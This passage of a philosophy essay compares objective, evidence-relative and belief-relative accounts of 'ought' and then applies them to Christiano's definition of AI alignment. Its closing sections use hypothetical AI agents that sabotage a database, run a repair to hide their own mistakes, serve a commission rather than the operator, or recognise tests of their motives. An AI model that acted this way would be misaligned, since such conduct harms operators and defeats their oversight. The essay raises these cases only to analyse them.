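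Mason accepts that the argument has a limit. Some people think that certain acts are forbidden whatever the results. Suppose that button A will kill one person, and that one of buttons B and C will kill 1,000 while the other kills nobody. Someone with an absolute rule against killing can't treat pressing A as a sensible compromise, because the rule forbids killing one person as strictly as killing 1,000. So the argument supports prospectivism only for theories that give weight to how good the results are. Most theories do this to some extent, including many with strict duties.

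An objectivist could agree with all of this as advice about how to choose, and keep the word "right" for the act that is actually best. Graham does something similar by calling the safe drug the less serious wrong. Mason replies that "best" already describes the act that would turn out best, so we don't need "right" to mean the same thing. If "right" has any other use, it seems to be to pick out what someone ought to do. That is a reasonable point about which vocabulary is more useful, but it doesn't show that objectivists are mistaken about Jill.

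### Prichard, Ross and the driver at the junction

Subjectivists take the argument about guidance further than prospectivists do. The most important early defence of their view is *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*, a 1932 lecture by the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard (2002). Prichard asks whether a person's obligation depends on the situation or on the person's thoughts about it. The lecture changed Ross's mind. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his 1939 book *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross called Prichard's reasoning conclusive and restated most of it.

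Prichard began by arguing that if objectivism is true, nobody can ever know that they have a particular duty. Suppose that I see a man who seems to have fainted, and I think that shouting would revive him. On the objective view, I have a duty to shout only if he has fainted and shouting would revive him. I can have good reason to think so, but I can't know it in advance. The same is true of every act that we do for its effects. Objectivism therefore also implies that nobody can ever do something because they know it to be their duty, and that a person might have a duty to do something they firmly believe is wrong.

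This argument relies on a very high standard for knowledge. Most people would say I know that my friend will hear me if I shout from across the table, and an objectivist could say that I know my duty in the same everyday way. Prichard's example of a driver doesn't rely on that standard. The driver is about to turn from a side road into a main road and can't tell whether anything is coming. If objectivism is true, he has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic, so if he slows down and finds the road empty, he should conclude that he was wrong to think he had to. But we don't think about it that way. Prichard pointed out that we often accept duties that are like taking out insurance for someone else's benefit, and we don't decide that the insurance was a mistake when nothing goes wrong.

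Prichard also answered the argument that advice presupposes an objective "ought". Suppose that A thinks he ought to vote for X, and B tries to change his mind by arguing that X won't behave as A expects. B seems to think that A's duty depends on how X will really behave. But Prichard thought that once the argument is over, we judge what A is bound to do by what A then believes, whether or not B has persuaded him. On this account, B is trying to give A a different duty, one that will have better results.

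Prichard still had to explain how my thinking that an act would help could make it my duty, since an act normally has its features whatever anyone thinks about it. His answer was that "ought" describes a person rather than an act. To say that I ought to shout is to say something about me, so it makes sense that it depends on my state of mind. Strictly speaking, I ought only to set myself to bring something about. Ross gives the example of a man who has become paralysed without knowing it. When he tries to move his hand, he makes the same effort as before, although nothing happens. Ross concludes that the effort alone can be his duty, because nothing else is his. This reverses Ross's earlier view that someone who carefully posts a book fails in his duty if a dishonest postman steals it.

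The simplest argument for subjectivism is that people can act only on the beliefs they have. Muñoz and Spencer quote an example from Parfit. Suppose I believe that I must act in a certain way to save your life. I know that I might be wrong, but I can't decide to do what would really save you instead, because I believe that this act would really save you. A subjectivist can say the same about evidence. A doctor who has misread a study can't set aside her reading and follow what the study supports, because as far as she can tell she is already doing so.

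That's true at the moment when she decides. But she might have been able to reread the study first, and there are usually signs that a belief needs checking. A prospectivist claims only that she ought to have reasoned better with what she had, which people can learn to do. This doesn't require her to ignore her beliefs and somehow consult the evidence directly.

Mason explains in *Do the Right Thing* that Holly Smith keeps a principle of objective rightness and adds a ranked list of rules for people who are mistaken or uncertain about how that principle applies. The subjectively right act is the one picked out by the highest-ranked rule the person can use. Possible rules Mason mentions are maximizing expected utility and choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, although Smith doesn't settle the ranking. A doctor who can't calculate the expected utilities in Jill's case could still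 see that drug A's worst result is much better than B's or C's. Mason objects that any ranking is likely to be arbitrary, since the best way to deal with uncertainty varies from case to case. A person might also not know the rules or their order.

### Where the two views disagree

Prospectivists and subjectivists disagree only when someone's credences don't match the evidence, and even then they often recommend the same act. Let p be the probability that drug B is the cure. Drug B's expected utility is:

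100p − 1000(1 − p) = 1100p − 1000

This is greater than drug A's 80 when p is greater than 1080/1100, or about 0.982. A gap between the evidence and a doctor's credence changes the verdict only if the two numbers are on opposite sides of this threshold:

| Probability that B is the cure, on the evidence | Doctor's credence in this | Evidence-relative verdict | Belief-relative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
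| 0.5 | 0.9 | A (B scores −450) | A (B scores −10) |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | A (B scores −450) | B (B scores 89) |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | A (B scores 67) | B (B scores 89) |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | B (B scores 89) | A (B scores −10) |

The doctor in the second row is far too confident. On the belief-relative view she ought to give drug B, but on the evidence-relative view that would be a terrible choice, with an expected utility 530 lower than the alternative. The doctor in the third row makes a much smaller mistake, which lowers expected utility by 13. The doctor in the last row is too cautious. On the belief-relative view she ought to give drug A, although someone who reasoned properly from the same evidence would give B.

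The threshold depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. With Zimmerman's numbers, which include a much smaller penalty for death, it is about 0.933. When the worst outcome is very bad, a person needs a very high probability of success before taking the gamble, so slight overconfidence can change what the belief-relative standard recommends.

The doctor in the second row doesn't seem to have done what she ought to have done. If John dies, his family will want to know why she was 99% sure when the literature gave B no more support than C. She could reply that B was the sensible choice given how sure she was, but that wouldn't be much of an answer. Subjectivists can agree that she is open to criticism. They would say that she went wrong earlier, when she read the literature carelessly, and that by the time she chose a drug she could only do what seemed best.

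### Sincere fanatics

Kiesewetter sets the belief-relative view aside partly because it seems to let people escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, even when they have overwhelming evidence for it. Zimmerman objects, as Mason reports, that if people act rightly whenever they do what they believe is best, then someone as misguided as Hitler could be acting rightly.

The answer depends on which beliefs count. Ross distinguished three acts that we might call right:

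- The act that suits the actual circumstances.
- The act that suits the circumstances as the agent believes them to be.
- The act that the agent thinks suits those believed circumstances.

If an agent is wrong about the facts, the act that suits the circumstances it believes it is in may not suit the real ones. The agent may also make a moral mistake and misjudge which act suits the believed circumstances. The belief-relative formula selects the act that does suit them. It uses the true values of the results, so it doesn't excuse a fanatic who knows the facts and thinks that some people's deaths don't matter.

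Subjectivism does less well with a fanatic whose mistakes are factual. Suppose rumours convince a man that his neighbours are poisoning the town's water and will kill thousands of people unless he attacks them. He values lives correctly, and given his credences the attack has the highest expected utility. A prospectivist can say that he ought not to attack, because rumours don't make the story at all likely. A subjectivist has to say that he ought to attack, and criticise something else, such as how he came to believe the rumours. This is probably the clearest advantage of judging by the evidence.

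Ross went further and defended the act that the agent thinks suitable, even when the agent's moral views are wrong. He thought we would blame a person more for acting against his convictions than for following mistaken ones, and that if we blame the sincere person at all, it should be for earlier acts that dulled his moral sense. But Ross also said that such a person should be ashamed of acting on a bad moral view, and that conscience can be "very much mistaken". So he didn't recommend that people be satisfied with sincerity.

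### Rules that no one can break

Ross's reason for judging an act by the agent's beliefs makes it hard to consider only factual beliefs. He thought it was paradoxical to tell someone to do an act because of consequences he doesn't expect it to have. But it seems just as paradoxical to tell him to do the act that suits his factual beliefs when he thinks a different act suits them. If we allow for false factual beliefs because people can't act on beliefs they lack, it's unclear why we shouldn't allow for false moral beliefs too. A doctor might also miscalculate expected utility and believe that B scores higher than A with p = 0.5. By this reasoning, she ought to do whatever she thinks she ought to do.

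At that point the rule is little use as a standard. Zimmerman complained that people could always find out their obligations by looking inward, and that someone with no view about what was best would have no obligations. Mason compares Ross's rule to an instruction to write down the lottery numbers you think are most likely to win. Every set is equally likely, so you can follow the instruction by writing down any of them. Likewise, someone who has no idea whether keeping a promise matters more than helping a stranger learns nothing from being told to do what seems morally most suitable.

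People break Ross's rule whenever they act against their own conscience, as they often do, but they can't break it by mistake. The formula with credences and true values is easier to break. If a doctor's credence in B is 0.5 and she gives B anyway because she is impatient or can't do the sum, she does what she ought not to do in the belief-relative sense.

She may not be able to tell by looking inward, either. Prichard admitted that in borderline cases a person can't tell whether she thinks an effect likely enough to give her a duty. Near the threshold in Jill's case, for example, a credence of 0.980 in B gives drug B a score of 78, so she ought to give A, but a credence of 0.985 gives it a score of 83.5, so she ought to give B. Hardly anyone could say which of these credences they had.

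Mason proposes stopping the slide by keeping something outside the agent's control in the standard. Someone can follow her conscience whatever her values are, but to act subjectively rightly she has to start with roughly the right values. A baseball player can misjudge the rules or the strategy and still be playing baseball, but someone playing a completely different game can't play baseball well or badly. For someone who has roughly the right values, Mason thinks the subjective obligation is to try to do well by morality, which includes staying alert to the chance that one's beliefs are wrong. The overconfident doctor might fail at this even if she never suspected that she had misread anything. This standard is harder to satisfy than one based only on her beliefs when she picks up the drug, so it's a partial answer to the worry that subjectivism could excuse almost anything, from a careless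 doctor to a badly behaved AI system.

### Whose evidence counts

Prospectivists avoid these problems, but they have to say which evidence counts. The evidence can't include everything anyone has discovered, because then Jill ought to give drug B as soon as a laboratory somewhere identifies the cure. It also can't be limited to what she has noticed, because then a doctor could improve her position by being inattentive.

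Kiesewetter counts a fact as part of a person's evidence if she would take it into account when using her rational capacities properly. A study that Jill has misread is therefore part of her evidence, just as the log entry that the database agent misread is part of its evidence, but an article she has never heard of isn't. Mason deliberately sets the standard at a reasonable agent rather than a perfectly rational one. Perfect rationality would be too demanding, and a perfectly rational person would never get into many of the situations real people face. It may not even make sense to ask what such a person would believe in them.

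Mason reads Jackson's standard as a mixture of what the agent actually believes, the true values, and probably also the probabilities that would be reasonable given the agent's beliefs. A doctor who believes something crazy about drug B but reasons well from that belief would pass Jackson's test and fail Mason's.

A subjectivist can object that this standard has the same fault that prospectivists found in objectivism. Suppose a tired doctor has read the study as carefully as she can and still got it wrong. She can't use a more capable doctor's reasoning, just as Jill can't use the identity of the cure. Ross similarly said that other people's knowledge doesn't make it reasonable for an agent to act as if he had it. Prospectivists have to accept that the tired doctor does something she ought not to do but isn't to blame. So they need blameless wrongdoing too, though much less often than objectivists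 do, and never for a doctor who handles the evidence perfectly.

### Advice that brings new evidence

Prospectivists still have to explain the case of the colleague who knows the cure and tells Jill that she ought to give drug B. According to Mason, Zimmerman's explanation is that the colleague is telling a lie that she is morally obliged to tell. Mason finds this clumsy and suggests that the colleague's statement is short for "The evidence from my point of view points to B." Jill would respond by asking what the evidence was, rather than by saying that the statement was false.

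Kiesewetter's neater solution is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she has when she acts, not when somebody makes the judgment. By the time she picks up a drug, she will have heard her colleague's advice, so the advice is true partly because giving it changes her evidence. This is a little odd, but it gives believable answers when Jill doesn't hear the advice or doesn't trust it. If the colleague is out of earshot, she ought to give A. If she hears the advice but has good reason to distrust the colleague, she also ought to give A. If she has no good reason for her distrust, she ought to give B, because she is ignoring evidence that she has.

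This also makes it hard to explain why looking for evidence counts as finding out what Jill ought to do. If she will be right to give A when she learns nothing and right to give B when she learns that it's the cure, she could reach a true answer just as easily by staying at home or destroying some of the evidence. Kiesewetter answers that what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have by then if she looked for evidence as she ought to. If her evidence tonight supports going to the library, and she would learn there that B is the cure, then it's already true tonight that she ought to give B tomorrow. But if the library has nothing, and an old colleague knows the answer but Jill has no reason to suspect it, the colleague's knowledge makes no difference to what she ought to do.

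This is not viciously circular, because whether Jill ought to start looking now depends only on the evidence she has now. She wants John to recover, and better information gives her a better chance of helping him, so she doesn't have to be looking for a true answer to a question about "ought".

### The value of asking

Kiesewetter's view needs some account of when Jill ought to look for evidence, and expected utility provides one. If a test would identify the cure but reduce the value of the outcome by 5, testing first has an expected utility of 95, compared with 80 for giving drug A without the test. So Jill ought to run the test by both the evidence-relative and belief-relative standards, although skipping it would be better by the fact-relative standard.

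More surprisingly, the two views still agree about the test when the doctor is 99% sure that B is the cure and her evidence supports only 0.5. She gives B a score of 89, which is less than 95, so she ought to test by her own lights too. If she does, she won't kill John. She would have to be more than about 99.5% sure before skipping the test seemed better to her. The most that she should be willing to lose by testing depends on her credence that B is the cure:

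| Credence that B is the cure | Score of B without the test | Best score without the test | Largest loss worth accepting for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −450 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 89 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 1.1 |

If the doctor has an unjustified confidence of 0.999, then judged by her own beliefs she has almost no reason to check, even though acting on that confidence would kill her patient half the time. Judged by the evidence, she should still accept a loss of up to 20 to check. So a test that involves only a small loss protects against moderate overconfidence on either standard, but it protects against extreme overconfidence only on the evidence-relative standard.

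Most advice is less reliable than this test. Suppose Jill starts at 0.5 and asks a colleague who names the right drug 90% of the time, whichever drug is right. Whatever he answers, she will then be 90% sure of one drug. That drug scores −10, so she will still give A and gain nothing by asking. If the colleague is right 99% of the time, the drug he names scores 89, and asking is worth a loss of up to 9. The advice is useful only if he is right more than about 98.2% of the time, the same threshold Jill needs before she can responsibly give B.

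## The case for more than one "ought"

In the 2000 NFL draft, teams picked 198 players before Tom Brady, who became one of the best quarterbacks in the history of American football. The San Francisco 49ers picked Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played a regular-season game for them. Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, notes that some people will say the 49ers should have picked Brady instead, while others will disagree because Carmazzi was the smart choice given what anyone could have known. Still others will say that the 49ers should have picked Brady in one sense but were right to pick Carmazzi in another.

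Sepielli uses the name "Debaters" for philosophers who argue about whether what we ought to do depends on the facts or on the agent's evidence or beliefs. Moore, Graham, Mason and Zimmerman are Debaters. "Dividers", such as Parfit and Dorsey, think there is an objective "ought" and a subjective one, and that the interesting question is how they are related. A Divider would say that Jill objectively ought to give John drug B and subjectively ought to give him drug A, and that these claims don't conflict.

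### Two jobs for "ought"

One reason to keep both "oughts" is that they serve different purposes. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, Richard Chappell says that the objective "ought" identifies the best decision, the one an ideal observer would advise and hope for. The rational "ought" identifies the wisest decision given the agent's evidence, and departing from it indicates some failure in the agent. Suppose John's sister knows that B is the cure but can't reach Jill. She will hope Jill gives him B, even though she knows Jill would have to be reckless to do it. Her hope and her judgment of Jill both make sense, and she needs both "oughts" to express them.

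Chappell suspects that little is left to argue about once we separate these roles. Objectivists may just be emphasizing what a conscientious doctor cares about, which is how well her patient John does, while their opponents emphasize how she should choose.

Parfit distinguished his three senses of "wrong" for a similar reason. If we use only some of them, he wrote in a passage that The Philosophers' Magazine quotes, "we and others may needlessly disagree." But Sepielli is cautious about dismissing the whole debate as a misunderstanding. The Debaters are competent speakers who think carefully about words. They know that others accuse them of talking past each other and still think they disagree, which is some evidence that they do.

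### Where the subjective "ought" comes from

Dividers have to explain how the two "oughts" relate. According to Dorsey, the traditional answer is that you subjectively ought to do whatever you would be objectively required to do if your beliefs were true. Parfit's definitions have this form.

Dorsey thinks the traditional answer fails when someone is unsure, and adapts an example from Allan Gibbard to show why. A driver who is late for a meeting approaches a pedestrian crossing. He believes nobody is crossing but isn't certain. If his belief were true, it would be best to keep going at full speed. So the traditional answer implies that he subjectively ought to keep going, when he clearly ought to slow down.

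Dorsey's solution is to start from reasons instead of from verdicts about what someone ought to do. The weight of a subjective reason depends on how much the corresponding fact would matter if it were true and on how confident the agent is that it is true. The simplest rule is to multiply the two. Suppose that a pedestrian on the crossing would be a reason of weight 0.8 to slow down, an empty crossing would be a reason of weight 0.2 to keep going, and the driver's credence that somebody is there is 0.3:

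- Slow down: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Keep going: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The driver ought to slow down. If his credence that somebody was there fell to 0.1, the weights would be 0.08 and 0.18, and he could keep going.

This also helps with an objection from Gibbard. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1,000 if it lands heads and losing $800 if tails. To know whether you objectively ought to take the bet, we need to know only how the coin will land and that more money is better than less. But to know whether you subjectively ought to take it, we need to know how badly losing $800 would hurt you. Gibbard concluded that we can't define the subjective "ought" in terms of the objective one.

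The same is true in Jill's case. Suppose drug A would leave John severely disabled, so that its value is −900 instead of 80. Jill still objectively ought to give B if B is the cure, and C if C is. But A's expected utility is now lower than the −450 of B and C, so she subjectively ought to give one of those. Her subjective "ought" depends on how good each result would be, which a list of the best acts in each state leaves out. So Dorsey seems right that the subjective "ought" comes from something objective, but it comes from the values or reasons, not from the objective "ought".

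Hansson (2010), in *Objective or Subjective ‘Ought’?*, reaches a similar conclusion in another way. Hansson uses the example of an indecisive terrorist to argue that a claim about what someone subjectively ought to do can be true or false even when the matching objective claim is neither. If so, we can't define the subjective "ought" in terms of the objective one, but we might still be able to do the reverse.

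Drug D, which works or fails through a random process in the body, seems to have this structure. If Jill gives drug A instead, there may be no fact about whether she objectively ought to have given D. But if she is 90% confident that D would work, she subjectively ought to give it.

### An "ought" that takes its information from the context

Dividers can hold that "ought" has a single meaning that is relative to a body of information, which the context supplies. Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, finds this contextualist view more plausible than the view that "ought" is ambiguous in the way that "bank" is. When Jill says "I ought to give him A" and a colleague who knows the cure says "She ought to give him B", the claims can both be true, because each is relative to the speaker's own evidence.

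The Philosophers' Magazine article raises a problem for the idea that an act can be right or wrong "given only" some limited set of facts. Suppose we say a woman ought to do something, given only that she promised to do it. We can't imagine a world in which her promise is the only fact, and whether the promise binds her depends on other facts, such as whether someone forced her to make it.

Probabilities seem to solve this problem. Jill's evidence spreads probability over complete states of the world, each of which answers every relevant question, including which drug is the cure. The evidence-relative formula adds up the value of an act across those states, so it doesn't require a judgment about what Jill ought to do in a world that contains only a few facts.

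A harder problem for anyone who wants just two or three "oughts" comes from Schroeder (2018), in *Getting Perspective on Objective Reasons*. Xiao can open one of four envelopes and keep what is inside. They contain $4,000, $5,000, $6,000 and nothing. Xiao knows that envelope 1 contains $4,000, but doesn't know which of the others is which. Her friend Ying also knows that envelope 2 contains $5,000, and Zach knows what is in all four. Neither friend can communicate with her. The expected values for each of them are:

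| Person | Envelope 1 | Envelope 2 | Envelope 3 | Envelope 4 | What Xiao ought to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | $4,000 | $3,667 | $3,667 | $3,667 | Envelope 1 |
| Ying | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Envelope 2 |
| Zach | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $0 | Envelope 3 |

Each conclusion is sensible. But Ying can't mean what Xiao ought to do given her own evidence, because that favours envelope 1. He can't mean what she ought to do given all the facts either, because he knows that another envelope contains $6,000. With more envelopes, Schroeder can add as many partly informed friends as he likes, each with a different opinion. A contextualist can accept all these opinions, but a fixed list of three senses doesn't include one that fits Ying's.

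Contextualism makes it harder to explain disagreement. If Ying says "Xiao ought to take envelope 2" and Zach replies "No, she ought to take envelope 3", Zach seems to contradict Ying, yet on the contextualist view they could both be right. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane instead hold a relativist view, on which whether the claim is true depends on the information of the person assessing it. Zach can then correctly reject what Ying said. Chappell draws a more sceptical conclusion from the way people talk. He thinks that "What should I do?" amounts to "What should I do relative to the relevant evidence?", and that there is no absolute fact about which evidence is relevant.

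Schroeder tries to keep the idea that what Xiao objectively ought to do depends on the balance of objective reasons by bringing those reasons within a perspective. He relies on expressivism about probability, the view that someone who says a glass is 20% likely to contain petrol is expressing a credence, not describing the world. Ying can then treat the claim that envelope 2 has an expected value of $5,000 as an objective reason for Xiao to take it. Zach knows more, so he accepts different reasons. All three friends are making judgments about what Xiao objectively ought to do.

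To accept this, we have to give up a natural way of reasoning. Ying knows the $6,000 is in envelope 3 or envelope 4. If it's in 3, Xiao ought to take 3, and if it's in 4, she ought to take 4. It seems to follow that Xiao ought not to take 2, but Schroeder denies this. He points out that similar reasoning fails for "might". Wherever the money is, Zach knows it isn't in the other envelope, but Ying is still right to say it might be in either.

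On Schroeder's view, Jill can't infer that she objectively ought not to give drug A, so the two "oughts" never conflict from her own point of view. Rejecting that inference would also prevent the new miners puzzle, which starts from the claim that there is one particular shaft you objectively ought to block. But Jill can still ask which drug would in fact cure John, and that is what his sister cares about. Schroeder thinks there is better evidence for contextualism than for expressivism, and hopes contextualists can find a way to copy his solution.

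### The agent still has to choose

In Zimmerman's version of the case, which Risberg quotes, Jill can give John only one drug. Drug A is in fact best for him, Jill believes that B is, and her evidence favours C. A well-informed adviser tells her that she objectively ought to give A, subjectively ought to give B and prospectively ought to give C. Annoyed, Jill asks, "Which 'ought' ought I to act on?" She wants to know what she is obligated to do, and she can't be obligated to give all three drugs.

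Risberg calls this the tie-breaking problem. It doesn't help to tell Jill that she objectively ought to follow the objective "ought", because it's equally true that she subjectively ought to follow the subjective one. Jackson, who accepted "an annoying profusion of 'oughts'", said that he meant the one most immediately relevant to action. If this means the one that people usually follow, it only describes what people do, and Jill still doesn't know what to do. If it means the one that she ought to follow, we can ask whether that "ought" is itself objective or subjective.

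Zimmerman's version is less damaging than it looks, because the adviser has already told Jill that A is the best drug. If she trusts the adviser, she now believes this, and her evidence supports it too. Her earlier mistake about B and the old evidence for C no longer matter, so she ought to choose A in all three senses of "ought".

Jackson's original case is better for the Debaters, because in it Jill knows that she subjectively ought to give A even though it isn't what she objectively ought to give. Sepielli replies that she doesn't have to choose between the two "oughts". He defines what someone subjectively ought to do as their best try at doing what they have objective reason to do. When Jill judges that giving A is her best try, she has already taken into account that A isn't the best drug. Sepielli compares this with sharing goods among several people. The fair division may be nobody's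 favourite, but once we know that it's fair, we don't have to go on to weigh fairness against each person's first choice.

This is a good answer for Jill, but it concedes much of the Debaters' position. If she should always follow the subjective "ought" when she can see that the two differ, then the subjective "ought" settles deliberation, much as Kiesewetter claims. Dividers can accept this and still use the objective "ought" for what John's sister hopes and what Jill learns afterwards.

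Jill might also be unsure how to deal with uncertainty, for example whether to maximize expected utility or avoid the worst possible result. Sepielli would then add another "ought", and another if she were unsure about that one. He thinks people in practice stop wondering at some point, so nobody is stuck waiting for answers at ever higher levels. But he admits this isn't fully satisfying, because it's hard to say why someone who happens to stop wondering is better guided than someone who takes a leap of faith.

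Risberg thinks the question that remains is simply what to do, which isn't a question about any "ought". Suppose you could prevent great suffering by lying, but you learn that, all things considered, you ought never to lie. You might tell the truth, decide to lie anyway, or still be undecided. So even someone who knew every truth about what they ought to do could be undecided about what to do. On this view, we answer the remaining question by forming an intention rather than a belief, and it has no true answer.

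Risberg suggests that people ask what they ought to do when making decisions because they sometimes don't notice the difference between the two questions, are sometimes just curious, and often want to do the right thing. A Debater could say that someone who knows what they ought to do and still hesitates is being irrational. Risberg replies that we can also ask whether to be rational. That may be so, but it doesn't help Jill much, because she was ready to act and needed to know how to weigh a full cure against the risk of killing John.

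Debaters also need to show that there is a single "ought" with final authority. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) discuss the possibility that several equally good accounts of what makes a standard authoritative pick out conflicting standards. They don't endorse this possibility but think philosophers have neglected it.

We also use words like "ought" and "wrong" for purposes other than choosing what to do. Sepielli considers the reply that whether someone should apologize or pay compensation depends on whether their act was wrong, full stop. A Divider, who accepts more than one "ought", can ask directly whether an apology or compensation is due. If a drug that all the evidence favoured harms a patient, we can ask whether the hospital owes him money and whether the doctor was careless without first deciding whether prescribing it was "really"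 wrong.

### Three questions about one repair

We can treat an AI system's actions in the same way. Take the database agent that misread the log and ran repair B.

- **Was it the best thing to do?** No, because repair C was the one that would have worked.
- **Was it sensible on what the system could know?** No, because the log didn't favour B over C.
- **Did it serve the principal by the system's own lights?** Yes, because the agent was trying to recover the data and was confident that B would do it.

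If the agent had read the log properly and run repair A, the answers would have been no, yes and yes. Anyone who sums up its behaviour in one word, such as "aligned", has to decide which question they are answering.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose the log clearly showed that C was the safe repair, but an agent that wanted to destroy the data misread the log and ran C because it thought C would erase everything. Given what the agent believed, running C was sabotage, even though it was the best thing to do and the evidence supported it.

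## What "trying to do what the operator wants" judges

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The agent that ran repair B can meet this condition even though it erased the database, because it was trying to recover the company's data. The saboteur that ran repair C can't meet it, because it was trying to destroy the data, although it happened to restore everything.

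Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Assistants like that still get things wrong, and he lists several errors that an aligned system could make:

- It misunderstands an instruction, or is wrong about what H wants at that moment.
- It doesn't know enough about the world to see that an act will have a bad side effect.
- It doesn't know enough about H to see that a side effect is bad.
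- It builds an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

Most of these are everyday office mistakes, but the last could be a disaster. If the database agent writes a second agent to watch the logs, and the second agent turns out to have harmful aims of its own, the first agent is still aligned. So "aligned" doesn't mean "safe" here, and Christiano doesn't suggest that it does. Teaching an assistant more about the world or about H makes it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

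### Apples and oranges

In Christiano's main example, an assistant thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether the assistant is trying to do what H wants depends on how we read "what H wants". On the *de dicto* reading, which is the one Christiano means, the assistant is trying to do what H wants because it is aiming at "whatever H wants" under that description. On the *de re* reading, it would have to be aiming at the particular thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, so it is not.

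The two readings also come apart when an assistant is lucky. Imagine one that buys oranges only because the store pays it a commission on them:

| What the assistant does | Aligned de dicto? | Aligned de re? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys apples because it wrongly thinks H likes them | Yes | No |
| Buys oranges because it knows H likes them | Yes | Yes |
| Buys oranges to earn a commission | No | Yes |

If H's tastes change, the assistant that works for commission will keep buying oranges, while the one that bought apples will buy whatever H likes as soon as it finds out what that is. This is a good reason to prefer the de dicto reading for predicting what a system will do next.

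The de re reading is fact-relative about H's wants because the verdict depends on what H actually wants, which the assistant may not know. The de dicto reading depends instead on what the assistant believes H wants, so it is belief-relative about them. The definition is also belief-relative about the rest of the world. An assistant that knows H wants oranges is still trying to do what H wants if it goes to a store that has none. On the de dicto reading, this holds even if the assistant is wrong about both the store and what H wants.

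This seems more lenient than the belief-relative standard for Jill, which used the true value of each result. But what H wants is also a fact about the world, so we can treat it as one more thing the assistant is uncertain about. The aim of doing what H wants stays fixed. Christiano also allows an aligned system to make moral and psychological errors. Mason thought that acting subjectively rightly requires roughly the right values, whereas Christiano requires only that the system try to do what H wants.

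An assistant that isn't sure what H wants can often ask. According to Christiano, an aligned one would decide whether to ask by making its best guesses about how much the choice matters to H, how likely it is to be right and how annoying the question would be. Suppose that the right fruit is worth 10 to H, the wrong fruit is worth 2 and a question costs 1. An assistant that is 80% confident in apples would compare:

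- Buy apples: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
- Ask first: 10 − 1 = 9

It should ask. At 90% confidence, buying apples scores 9.2, so it should just buy them. If the assistant wrongly thinks that asking would reduce the value to H by 3, asking seems to score only 7, so it buys apples without asking. H may then get the wrong fruit because the assistant was wrong about both the fruit and the effect of asking. Christiano counts misjudging when it's all right to interrupt as an error that an aligned system could make.

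### A motive, not an act

Christiano uses "aligned" to describe an assistant's motives rather than its acts, so calling a system aligned is not quite the same as saying that it does what it ought to do in the belief-relative sense.

The agent that ran repair A to hide its mistakes chose the best act given its own credences, but it wasn't trying to do what the company wanted.

An agent can also have the right motive but miscalculate, running repair B when its own credences favour A. It is still trying to save the data. So a system can be aligned while falling short of all three standards at once.

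The line between a bad motive and poor ability isn't perfectly sharp. If an agent ran commands that it couldn't undo and never looked at the log, we would start to doubt that it was trying very hard. An assistant who cares about the result usually checks it, so carelessness is some evidence about motive.

A single act can't show the motive, so we would have to change the situation. If both assistants that bought oranges learned that H now wants pears, the one that earns a commission on oranges would not switch. But an assistant that only wants a good tip would switch as readily as one that wants to please H. To tell those two apart, we would need a case in which H will never find out what the assistant did. Each test rules out some motives and leaves others, and a capable system might recognise the test.

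Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because it's unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible.

He thinks that "what H wants" is an even bigger problem than "trying". The company that forgot its promise to delete some customers' records wants every record back, but it would be horrified to get them all. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent should aim to return them all.

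### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the definition in a comment on Christiano's post. He thought Christiano was dividing the work of building a helpful AI into building a system that is trying to do what we want and making it competent enough to succeed. Another way to divide the work is to define the behaviour we want and then find a way to produce it.

Shah preferred this mainly because it puts the urgent difficulty into one part, the AI's motivation. A well-motivated AI could still make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. If we start from a definition of good behaviour, we have to get both the definition and the optimisation right. A slightly wrong definition can be very dangerous because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when someone optimises for it. Shah expected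 small faults in motivation or competence to do less damage.

He also pointed out that people already manage the motivation part. We can easily imagine a person who is trying to help us, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for our goals and carry it out. A system that is trying to help can also ask questions and accept correction as it goes, which is hard to fit into a scheme where we have to define everything first. Shah admitted that the approach was informal and that few people had worked on it.

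Shah's main reason depends on what mistakes the AI would make. Erasing one company's database is bad, but the company will probably survive. A well-meaning AI that builds an unaligned successor could do much more harm, an exception Shah himself mentioned.

Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, liked the division but not the suggestion that everything urgent falls on the motivation side. Dai thought it was crucial and urgent to help people understand their own values and to protect those values from manipulation by other AIs, both of which the division would treat as problems of competence. In Dai's examples, an AI that is sincerely trying to help us produces moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or gives people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up.

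Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help us understand our values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until we do. Dai agreed that realising this would be easy but thought that helping would be much harder. Dai also asked how an AI could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what we valued. If it has very little idea what matters, almost anything it does could turn out to be a terrible mistake. This is a serious difficulty for the view that good motives are enough, because an AI could try to be cautious and still not know which actions to avoid.

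Christiano accepted that it's bad to use a definition to settle which research matters most, but he still thought motivation was more urgent. He roughly estimated the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective" years at more than one in three, and thought that in those cases misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future. That gives an expected loss of about 7%, or 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about ten times less cost-effective.

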